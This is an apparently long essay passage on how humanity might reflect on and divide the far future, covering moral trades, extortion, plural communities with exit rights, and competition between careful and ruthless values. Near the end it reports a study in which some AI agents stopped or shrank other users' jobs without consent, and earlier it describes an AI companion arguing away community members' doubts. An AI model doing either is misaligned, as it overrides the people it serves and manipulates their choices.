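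Surrogate goals could spare the animals, but Alice's threats would be just as profitable. Compassionate groups might still lose their wealth and influence to ruthless ones, though with less suffering.

A person can also start doing something others hate, without making any threat, in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord's example is a man who starts eating meat for this reason. Something similar happened under a United Nations climate program that gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced extra gas in order to destroy it.

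Ord replies that if offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That is convincing for diets and gases, but someone who could end the torture of a million minds today by paying may find it very hard to refuse on principle. A safer rule would be to pay people only for giving up things they were already doing before anyone offered money. This rule would be hard to apply to a new practice, such as creating digital minds, because there would be no earlier record to compare with.

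### Goods that everyone wants and nobody buys

Groups can also miss a good trade because each leaves the others to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. No one person wants such a thing enough to pay for it alone, although everyone might gain if they all paid.

Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilizations that all the owners value. Per galaxy, each owner values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilizations, and cares almost nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all switched to happy civilizations, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone would be a thousand times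 better off.

The gain from switching to a shared project is the number of people who join divided by how many times more each person values their private project than the shared one. Everyone gains if this ratio is above 1.

| People who join | Private projects valued 10 times as much | Private projects valued 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

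A balance of power among 20 rulers may therefore do no more for shared moral goals than a single dictator would. In the last column, all 20 rulers have good reason to spend everything on themselves, even if they trust one another completely. Spreading power much more widely would fix this, but it would also make it harder to get everyone to contribute.

Each owner would most like to keep simulating themselves while the others fund the civilizations. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody can leave the cost to the rest. But if each of the million owners had a 99.999 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them signed would be only about 0.005 percent. If 90 percent of the signatures were enough, each owner would hope that enough others signed. An owner could also edit their values to stop caring about happy civilizations, so that nobody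 would ask them for money.

Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme fully solves this problem, and for now prefers governments that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. This is a good argument against dividing the future among millions of fully independent communities. It is a weaker argument for a world guardian, because Forethought thinks a fairly small number of governments might be enough. A government that can tax people could also ban what minorities value, so it would need strict limits.

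The argument also depends on what people turn out to want. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income, and wouldn't give more if their money did more good. If people's private wants are limited, a dictator might need few resources to satisfy his own and could spend the rest on shared goods, while millions of separate owners would each have private wants to satisfy first. Cooperation could also fund the wrong things. Someone who values a benefit to their own nation 100 times as much as a benefit to all humanity would rather fund national projects with a billion fellow citizens than global projects with ten billion people. A large coalition might even agree to punish wrongdoers excessively.

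### Selling what nobody understands yet

If a long reflection is supposed to change what people want, trading before it ends can be a mistake. Neyman's imaginary treaty of 1700, in which England traded Canada for the Milky Way, could have pleased everyone who signed it, because the other powers would have given up nothing useful by their own values. Even Canada was hard to value. *Religion, Colonising and Trade* describes how Britain, after the Seven Years' War, weighed it against the sugar island of Guadeloupe before keeping Canada and returning Guadeloupe to France.

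One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sees no need to prevent such deals, because later generations would ignore them. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between themselves. They often renegotiated it, and other countries mostly ignored it. But Spain and Portugal could not make the rest of the world comply. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust. Such contracts would also make a foolish trade much harder to undo.

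The homebodies could face this problem if they own half of every galaxy and there is a 30 percent chance that reflection will turn them into expanders. If they swap now, they get 99 if their values stay the same and almost nothing if they change, for an average of 69. If they wait and can still swap later, they get 84 on average, because they will still own half of the distant galaxies if they come to want them. Waiting is better if the chance of still being able to swap later is above about 56 percent.

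However, delay could make trade harder. Many people today would be content with a long, comfortable life, which would take only a tiny share of a galaxy's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once people have all that, their remaining wants may be ones that more resources always help to satisfy, which are the hardest to trade over. This is a reason to agree early on a few things, such as a ban on extortion and a decent minimum for every group, while leaving most of space unassigned.

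Temporary trades work well when each side only has to behave in a certain way. When the trade ends, Paul can start eating meat again, and a government can resume a project it suspended for a year. Such trades work badly for territory, because a tenant with a hundred-year lease on a galaxy could settle it, use up its energy and defend it against the owner.

Neyman instead suggests "unlocking" parts of space gradually, though he hasn't worked out how. One simple rule would let each generation assign at most a tenth of whatever remained, which would leave about 35 percent unassigned after ten generations. Someone would have to stop groups from taking more than their share, and the rule would fail if the tenth assigned by the first generation let its owner overpower everyone else.

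People not yet born can't take part in these negotiations. Governments could appoint trustees to speak for them, but the trustees would have to guess what future people will value. Giving them votes in proportion to their expected numbers would reward whichever group promised to create the most people who agreed with it. Neyman also warns against naming particular countries in lasting rules. If his watchman's instructions mentioned the United States and China, both might keep a special role long after most people had left them, as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power today.

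A trade could instead lapse unless people born after it was signed voted to renew it. That would give later generations a real say, as long as the buyer hadn't already used what it bought. But if parents or companies could choose the values of the people they created, a group that profited from the trade could make sure enough of the new voters approved of it.

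## Could many communities reflect in parallel instead of the whole world together?

If humanity reflected as one body, a moral mistake that almost everyone shared could shape all its conclusions. Plural reflection would divide the work among many communities, each living by its own idea of a good life. Members would have an exit right, the effective freedom to leave a community and join or found another.

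### From Nozick's utopia to an archipelago

The best-known version of this idea is in the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks readers to describe one society that would be best for Socrates, Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the reader's own parents. The exercise illustrates that people have different ideals, which Bader (2026) places at the start of Nozick's argument. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) adds that even if one pattern did suit everyone, human relationships are too complex for anyone to plan it in advance. Nozick therefore proposes a framework in which people try out many societies and abandon the bad ones. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, points out that Nozick equates this framework with the minimal state, the same night-watchman state that inspired Neyman's AI.

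In Nozick's thought experiment, anyone can imagine a world into existence, and its inhabitants can leave to imagine worlds of their own, so a creator who kept most of the benefits would soon be alone. Nozick calls worlds that people can leave "associations", and worlds that stop some of their inhabitants from leaving "east-berlins". Real people can't create a new world without effort or expense, so real communities can treat their members much worse before those members leave.

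The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) describes his "liberal archipelago", in which communities are islands in a sea of mutual toleration and the individual's only fundamental right is to leave. A community could deny its members a vote or a say in whom they marry, and the state could not reform it as long as members were free to go.

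The blogger Scott Alexander adds institutions in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), where a wizard discovers unsettled islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, and dieters found another that forbids leaving an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. A central government called UniGov stops the communities from invading or polluting one another. It also stops them from broadcasting unwanted media at one another, so each decides how much contact it has with the outside.

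### Why separate inquiries might find more

*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarizes a draft paper by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as early opposition to slavery was. Suppose that one community has a 10 percent chance of noticing a particular moral error. If twenty communities inquire independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one notices it. That community still has to convince the others, but it can show them a working society as well as an argument. If it is wrong, fewer people live with the consequences.

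Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, tries to estimate how many people should hold power for the future to go as well as possible. In one of its models, an auction distributes the resources of space. "Bodhisattvas" are people strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, whatever those are. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mainly about the Milky Way, so resources beyond it are cheap. The share of possible value that humanity achieves is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals.

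The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| People who hold power | Expected share of possible value | The same, if one in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 10,000 | 43 percent | 39 percent |
| 100,000 | 50 percent | 18 percent |
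| 1 million | 50 percent | almost nothing |

Forethought's best guess from several such models is 10,000 to a million powerholders, and probably more if fairness also counts. It thinks a lone destroyer probably couldn't do so much damage. The figures are very rough, since its estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. The case against a single ruler or a tiny group is much stronger than the case for any particular number.

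Good reflection may need far fewer people than the whole world. A dictator surrounded by flatterers has nobody to argue with, but Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement among equals to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders. Having about 10,000 makes it more likely that somebody champions a rare value system containing an insight the others lack. Adding more people beyond that helps less, because one of the 10,000 would probably already have asked AI to build the best case for every known value system.

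These figures are numbers of powerful people, not communities. A hundred communities with one ruler each have a hundred powerholders, while a single democracy can have millions. Forethought also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as people picked at random from today's population, but the founders of a close-knit community would differ much less. Dividing the world into communities therefore helps most if power is also spread widely inside them.

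MacAskill's idea of viatopia offers a reason to keep many communities going without knowing which is right. Viatopia is an intermediate state of society from which people could work out where to go next. It would keep many futures possible and have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their descendants usually find the choice appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down for safety.

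MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia among several. An archipelago of communities could be another, and would preserve options well. But his provisional list of what a viatopia needs also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, and dividing people into communities doesn't provide that.

### What it takes to leave

Kukathas (2013) notes in *Exit, freedom and gender* that the right of exit depends on the group a person is leaving, the society they hope to enter and their own status. In practice, a person needs at least four things to leave.

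| Requirement | What Alexander's UniGov provides | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A compulsory class about the other communities | The community convinces people that life outside is terrible |
| Somewhere to go | A capital that admits everyone | The capital is safe but has nothing the person values |
| Means to travel | A free ticket | The person loses a home, savings or children by leaving |
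| A community unable to hold its members | An army that punishes any coercion | The community is too strong for anyone to punish |

If each requirement held for 80 percent of members, independently of the others, only 41 percent could actually leave.

Alexander doubts that many people would use their exit rights even then. Americans can move fairly easily to Canada, or to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are.

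He also hopes that the threat of departures would make communities treat people better, because an oppressive factory owner would run out of workers. That depends on the community needing its members. A regime whose AI systems did all the work would lose nothing when people left, and might be glad to see its critics go. Leaving protects the critics, but it can also make the community's thinking worse by removing the people most likely to notice its mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 members are critics and half of the critics leave, their share of the community falls from 20 to 11 percent.

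### The people least able to go

Susan Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. Her article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) called for "realistic" rights of exit. *Multiculturalism and Feminism* retells her example of a 17-year-old student whose parents had arranged a marriage that would stop her from finishing high school. The girl said this had ruined her plans, but when a teacher raised the idea of refusing, she would not consider it because she said her faith required her to put her parents' wishes before her own.

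Fagan distinguishes three obstacles. A community can forbid something, punish people who do it, for example by banishing them, or shape its members so deeply that leaving would mean becoming someone else. A legal right of exit addresses the first two but does little about the third. Fagan draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law allowed these women to divorce, but they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband and that marriage made a girl a mature woman. Their parents would also face disgrace if their daughters came home.

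A woman who leaves her community can also lose her property or custody of her children. But *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the usual alternative, state intervention, often fails women too, because they rarely benefit when the state jails their relatives.

If nothing objective prevents a woman from leaving her community, many philosophers would infer from her decision to stay that she values the community more than she minds how she is treated. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, calls this the dominant view. Okin's student is a good reason to doubt it, since she plainly minded how she was treated and stayed out of duty.

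In his reply, *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) accepts that elites usually dominate their groups, that families bully daughters into marriage, and that many people comply because of how their community raised them, but he disagrees about the remedy. He argues that a state powerful enough to correct every community is more worth capturing, and that elites are better placed than the weak to capture it. He gives the example of Australia, where well-meaning officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Governments began to abandon the policy only in the 1970s. This is the kind of error to fear most in a long reflection, because a confident majority imposed it on people who could see the harm.

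Okin seems right about who can leave, and Kukathas about the danger of a central power. A partial solution is to help the person who leaves instead of governing the community. That person could receive refuge, a few years' income, a share of the family's property and a fair custody hearing. None of this requires the power to change a community's customs, but it does little for someone who can't imagine leaving.

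### Children, captive audiences and copies

A young child may not know that leaving is possible. UniGov therefore regulates child-rearing and sends a teacher to give every child a basic view of the world and directions to the nearest exit office. But because one authority would teach the same class on every island, a moral error in the lessons would reach every child. It would be safer if people from several rival communities taught the class, and if older children could spend a few months elsewhere. Neither measure would help much if parents could choose their children's values in advance.

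Persuasive AI could put adults in a similar position. Some people grow restless even under heavy censorship, but an AI companion that talked with each member every day could notice the first doubts and argue them away. Members could still leave through the exit office, but none would try to. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers as they come to trust them.

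A low departure rate would then reveal very little about whether people were free. Outsiders could learn more by inviting a random sample of members to live elsewhere for several months, with different advisers. If 1 percent of members normally left each year but 40 percent of the sample decided not to return, the community's AI would probably be part of the reason so few normally left. But the new advisers might also have persuaded people to stay away, so the sample would need to be spread over several destinations.

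The right to leave is even harder to guarantee for digital minds, because whoever runs the computer controls everything the mind perceives. MacAskill makes this point about offers to AI systems, which can't easily tell a genuine deal from a test that somebody has already run thousands of times. A community could set up a fake exit office and punish every mind that applied, until the minds learned to refuse real offers too.

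A digital mind that wants to leave also needs a computer elsewhere to run on, and a host may refuse a mind that could copy itself into a million voters. Even if the mind leaves, its old community can keep a backup and run it. That copy would have the same memories and the same wish to leave, but it would still be under the community's control. An exit right for digital minds would have to cover every copy, including stored ones, and inspectors would have as much trouble finding a hidden file as a hidden data center.

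### Who opens the gates?

Alexander's UniGov is a guardian, although he says that it does very little. It has the only army, collects taxes, controls what the islands may broadcast to one another and supervises how they raise their children. If a community threatens somebody who wants to leave, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. If UniGov's leaders came to favor one island's values, the other islands could not resist.

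Neighboring communities could try to protect people's ability to leave instead. Nozick called worlds that hold people "east-berlins", and East Germany provides a real test. More than 2.5 million people left the country between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall. Western governments took in those who escaped but would not risk a war to tear the wall down. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans. Tens of thousands left that way within weeks, and in November the East German government opened the wall. Hungary had given East Germans a way out without using an army, but only 28 years after the wall was built, and only because the Soviet Union chose not to intervene.

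Communities could improve on this by agreeing to trade only with those that let people leave, though this works only on communities that still need trade. Each could also keep an exit office in the others' territory, so that no single body controlled who could leave. If five outside communities had offices on an island, and its rulers had a 20 percent chance of corrupting each one, the rulers would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of corrupting all five, assuming the offices were independent.

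### Many communities, the same few advisers

Communities that are free to disagree may still end up thinking alike. MacAskill points out that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion. If every community consulted those companies' models about ethics, twenty communities might learn little more than one would alone.

The loss is easy to calculate for a question with a numerical answer. Averaging the estimates of N communities, whose errors have a correlation of r, is as good as averaging

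N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. The table compares a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, with the 0.77 that Spiro found among three AI models.

| Communities | Independent estimates they are worth at 0.2 | At 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

At the higher correlation, adding communities is almost useless. Spiro's models were forecasting events, without a community to argue with them, so their moral judgments might vary more than their forecasts did. People with different traditions would also ask them different questions. But those three models already came from three companies, so communities would need models that also differed in other ways, such as in their training data.

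Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* calls for public policy to secure the greatest possible diversity of models. Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, question the assumption that ideal reasoners who talked for long enough would all agree on one ethics. If the assumption is false, an AI that leads everyone to the same answer would erase differences that better reasoning would have preserved. Small communities probably couldn't afford to train a leading model, and if they adapted the same base model instead, their versions could share its flaws. These communities could at least do some of their thinking without AI.

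Contact between communities causes a similar problem. The benefits Forethought sees in disagreement depend on powerholders meeting one another instead of retreating among friends and flattering AIs. But communities in constant contact would pick up one another's mistakes. Alexander's islands, which can shut out whatever they like, might never hear that they were wrong. A sensible compromise would be for communities to work separately for some years, publish their conclusions and then argue about them.

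### Putting the answers together

When communities that worked independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence that it is right. Suppose a moral question has ten possible answers, and each community has a 30 percent chance of finding the correct one, with the other 70 percent split evenly among the nine wrong answers. If two communities agree, their answer is 62 percent likely to be right, and if three agree, 86 percent. If all three repeated the same AI's answer, it would still be only 30 percent likely to be right. The calculation also assumes that a correct answer exists, which Leibo and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

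Communities that disagree can often live differently. One can ban meat while another eats it, and each can watch how the other fares. They can't settle every question this way. If one community believes that digital minds can't suffer and creates a billion of them, its neighbors' more careful conclusions won't help those minds. Sending probes to other stars affects everyone. Communities would need to decide such questions together and have some way to stop any community that ignored the decision.

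The communities would also have to decide how to count votes. A community could gain votes by splitting if each community had one, or by creating more people if each person had one. To prevent this, the communities could divide the votes equally among everyone alive at the start, let people take their votes with them when they moved, and require parents and makers of digital minds to share their own votes with those they create. Communities would then gain no votes by splitting or creating people, and rulers would have a reason to treat people well enough to keep them. But a community with an especially persuasive AI could still gain votes by winning converts, whether or not its values were any better.

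## Do careful and reflective values survive competition?

A community could gain an advantage over its neighbors by having a persuasive AI, but also by being ruthless, growing faster or not stopping to reflect. If such advantages are large, dividing the world won't protect a long reflection, because the people who reflect will own less and less of the world.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave that name to the hopeful view that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so keep their share of influence. The term comes from the mathematics of games. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts, so the second player can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

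Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another works for people who want to fill it with happy lives. Both need energy, factories and security first. The second AI can do whatever the first does until the end, and then create happy lives instead of paperclips. If this assumption holds, a group with 30 percent of the world's resources today can expect about 30 percent of the influence whenever it finishes thinking, even if it doesn't yet know what it wants.

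In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but that human values still might if AI does the work. AI could protect those values much as a security guard protects other people's children.

But the owners would have to give their AI sensible instructions. Wei Dai objected that people make many mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the AI should do what its owner would want on reflection, which usually means gaining resources and leaving the owner in control of them. He still worries that people will hand their resources to AI systems with other goals.

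A group also loses influence by spending on the present, but Christiano expects this loss to occur only once. If one of two equal groups spends half its wealth on present needs and then competes as hard as the other, its share falls from 50 to 33 percent and stays there. A recurring handicap is much worse. If the group instead grows by 9 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent, its share falls to about 33 percent after 80 years and 1 percent after 500.

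### Races that everyone would rather call off

Carlsmith warns against confusing two problems. The first is that competitors may waste resources on a race they would all prefer to avoid, which an agreement can prevent. The second is that good values may themselves be a competitive disadvantage, and a rival who benefits from that has no reason to enter an agreement.

A simple contest shows how the waste arises. Two actors each hold 0.5 and compete for a prize of 1, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. An actor that spends x while its rival spends y ends with

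0.5 − x + x / (x + y)

When each makes its best reply to the other, both spend 0.25, split the prize and end with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the prize without spending anything, each would have had 1.

The waste grows with the number of rivals:

| Equal rivals | Each one spends | Share of the prize's value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 0.16 | 80 percent |
| 20 | 0.05 | 95 percent |

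Breaking the agreement is tempting because if one of two actors secretly spends 0.01 while the other spends nothing, it takes the whole prize and ends with 1.49. The parties would therefore need inspectors, but they would all have a reason to want them. Even the paperclip AI would sign, since it would get more paperclips. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because nobody wants the waste.

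### Burning the cosmic commons

The largest race of this type could be for the stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up an economy there and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches a system first keeps it. The colonists have different values, and the expansion lasts long enough for those differences to matter.

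Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilization fall behind, so after many generations the ones at the front are those who put everything into moving on. They launch seeds so recklessly that, on average, only one from each colony survives to found another. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists could waste an enormous amount and still leave some resources behind. These might include most of the starlight, if collecting it takes too long to be worthwhile for people in a hurry.

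At first, an agreement could end this race, because the early colonists want the stars for various purposes and would rather not burn them. But the race gradually selects for colonists who value expansion for its own sake and would refuse to stop, so an agreement that is possible before the first launch may be impossible later.

How quickly this happens depends on how far each seed can travel. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and limited resources. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in hops of ten light-years, but only ten in hops of 100 million light-years. Ten generations of machines with error-corrected instructions would produce very little variation for selection to act on.

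### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith calls agents that want only to grow and consume "locusts". A locust in the contest above would spend its whole 0.5, since it has no other use for the money. The other actor's best reply is to spend about 0.21, which wins 29 percent of the prize and leaves it with 0.59. It could steal the locust's strategy and win half the prize, but it would then end with only 0.5, leaving less for anything worthwhile.

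Copying competitors might require much less sacrifice in space. Carl Shulman argues that colonists with good values could race to the most distant galaxies within reach and only then start creating happy lives. Instructions for that later stage would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race can't go on forever.

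But suppose burning a whole galaxy makes the next probe 1 percent faster. Colonists who refused would be about 100 million light-years behind by the end of the same journey. They could burn galaxies too, and Shulman expects they would at first if the gain in speed were noticeable. Nobody knows how large the gain would be, and the outcome of the competition depends heavily on it.

Carlsmith also considers handicaps that could appear long before anyone reaches another galaxy.

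**Moral limits on tactics** stop a group from copying rivals that win by lying or stealing. The most competitive political system might be a tyranny, and a free society could match its methods only by giving up much of what it wanted to preserve. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith points out that this is a small sample of the systems that could exist. But honesty also has advantages, because other groups will be more willing to make agreements with people who keep them.

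A group that protects people has to spend more on defense than a rival AI that cares about nobody, and it has more to lose from a threat. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while the AI can keep copies of itself in many hidden places.

A long reflection means deliberately accepting delay, which can put a group behind its competitors. If two equal groups are doubling in size every year and one stops growing for three years, its share of their combined size falls from 50 to 11 percent. Reflection may also lead a group to give up useful strategies. A careful group might discover that its digital workers were suffering and change how it treated them, while a rival that never investigated would keep the cheaper methods.

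The group could let its AI systems keep growing and competing while its members think, an approach that follows from the strategy-stealing assumption. But the AI systems would then be deciding some of the questions the members were supposed to reflect on, such as which weapons to build, which territory to take and how to treat digital workers.

Carlsmith concedes that he can choose whichever rival makes good values look weakest. Many agents with bad goals would also have scruples, dependents or tastes that use up resources. Competition may never produce a pure locust, though he sees some pressure in that direction wherever loving power helps an agent gain more of it.

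An agreement with locusts won't solve the problem, so others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or stop them from growing. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He finds such control frightening, but thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of it. The need for this control is a serious argument for a guardian. A group of rivals could enforce the same ban, but only if they noticed the locusts before the locusts had grown much.

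Carlsmith also doubts that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, and consciousness may come with any mind sophisticated enough to understand itself. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough for people not to simply let competition run.

### What farming did to the foragers

Competition has overridden people's wishes on a vast scale before. Assadi writes that farming produced more food from the same land than foraging, so farmers became more numerous and usually won fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

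Modern life makes such pressure easy to underrate. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than coal or oil, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would make them more competitive. They survive anyway. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last:

- People today are far richer than they need to be to survive. If growth eventually reaches a limit and the population keeps rising, their descendants may have nothing to spare for practices that don't pay.
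- Technology changes so fast that competition has no time to weed out inefficient institutions before the conditions change again. If technology stops improving, it will have plenty of time.

Competition may also change what the competitors want. Digital minds could copy and modify themselves, and the versions that worked hardest would spread. Just as whales lost their feet, these minds might lose whatever doesn't help them work, perhaps including conscious experience. Stopping the competition later would not undo these changes, because the minds making the choice would already have different values.

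The case of farming is awkward in one way for supporters of reflection, because most of the farmers' descendants are now glad to have cities, medicine and books, and a vote among foragers probably wouldn't have produced any of these. Assadi doesn't claim that an unchosen future must be bad. But ordinary farmers' lives took thousands of years to improve, and nothing in the process guaranteed that they would.

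### Can competition create good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks this picture leaves out where human values came from. In a December 2025 talk, he argued that they evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Friendship helps people who may need each other later, and anger deters cheating. Competition also doesn't always make everything alike. Plankton live in much the same water and compete intensely for light, yet they are very diverse, partly because when one type becomes common, evolution favors others that can exploit it.

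Millidge lists conditions for this to work. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, and ways to punish cheats. They also have to communicate and remember how others behaved, and they can't be clever enough to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. AI could break several of these conditions. One system might become much stronger than the rest, and value merging might leave few separate agents to cooperate.

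The prisoner's dilemma shows why repeated meetings matter. Two players who will stop cooperating forever after any betrayal do better to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, given the payoffs used earlier for programs that read each other's code. Neighbors on Earth easily meet that condition, but colonists flying apart at close to the speed of light may never meet again.

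Millidge gives a good reason to expect agents that can help or hurt each other to cooperate, but not to expect them to treat the weak kindly. The farmers cooperated well with one another while they drove the foragers off their land.

### When AI agents share a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI agents behave when they serve people with competing wishes. It tested five advanced models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. The other settings involved a queue for software changes, a fully booked clinic and group orders such as a shared meal. In some runs a single agent served everyone, and in others each person had a separate agent.

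The separate agents did worse than the single agent in all four settings. In group orders, the single agent honored one person's specific request about twice as often. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in the other three settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome. Claude Opus 5 is an Anthropic model.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents with the best remedy |
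|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | Above the single agent, except in the largest teams |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 95 |

As the computing teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, which is evidence that scruples can reduce what a group achieves.

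Talking helped only sometimes. On the computing budget, Opus 5's agents achieved 30 percent of the best outcome when they could communicate and 7 percent when they couldn't. But in the clinic they did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients.

The remedies weaken the case that these results seem to make for a guardian. The computing teams improved when they got a leader who ranked jobs by value, but in the clinic, giving every agent the same three instructions was enough without a leader. In the group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout helped no more than running the scenario again. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent for a rerun without the rule.

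The study also provides little evidence about rivals with deeply opposed values. Each team used copies of one model, so ruthless agents never competed against scrupulous ones. The conflicts were mild, and useful compromises existed. AI judges decided whether an agent had consent to interfere, and nobody had checked these judges against human judgment. Most important, the single agent had no interests of its own, whereas the main worry about a guardian is that it will have them. Paliskara and colleagues add that people can't count on having a leader or good instructions in systems that develop without a designer.

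### Would strong defenses in space limit the loss?

If settled galaxies are easy to defend, locusts can take only what nobody has claimed. Rob Wiblin presents Millidge's analysis of a war between two advanced civilizations in galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. An attacker with giant lasers would be aiming at where targets were five million years before the beam arrived. A missile traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light would give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years to prepare, and a nudge would be enough to send it off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Even an AI that valued only paperclips would probably get more of them by staying at home than by attacking.

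A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space, and therefore estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. The same commenter sees about a 40 percent chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached and that no ordinary defense would stop.

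The advantage also depends on how a civilization lives. Wiblin explains that the safest civilization would scatter into billions of habitats on unpredictable paths. Planets are easy targets because an attacker can calculate where they will be millions of years from now. People who wanted to keep living on Earth would be far more exposed than their rivals.

Strong defenses could also make the first division of space permanent, which would hurt a group that pauses to reflect while others launch. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) assumes that settled systems are easy to hold, and still predicts a frantic race for the empty ones. But if all groups pause together for a century, they lose very little, because galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years.

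Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants. He also identifies a period when others could still correct a breach, because later ships can overtake anyone who leaves early while technology near Earth is improving quickly. Suppose a group leaves secretly at a tenth of the speed of light, and a ship five times as fast follows a century later. The ship catches the group 12.5 light-years from Earth. But if the group travels at 99 percent of the speed of light and its pursuers, again a century behind, travel at 99.9 percent, the chase covers about 11,000 light-years, and the group can settle many systems on the way. If AI takes technology close to its physical limits within a few decades, the period of easy correction could end before a reflection lasting one human lifetime is finished.
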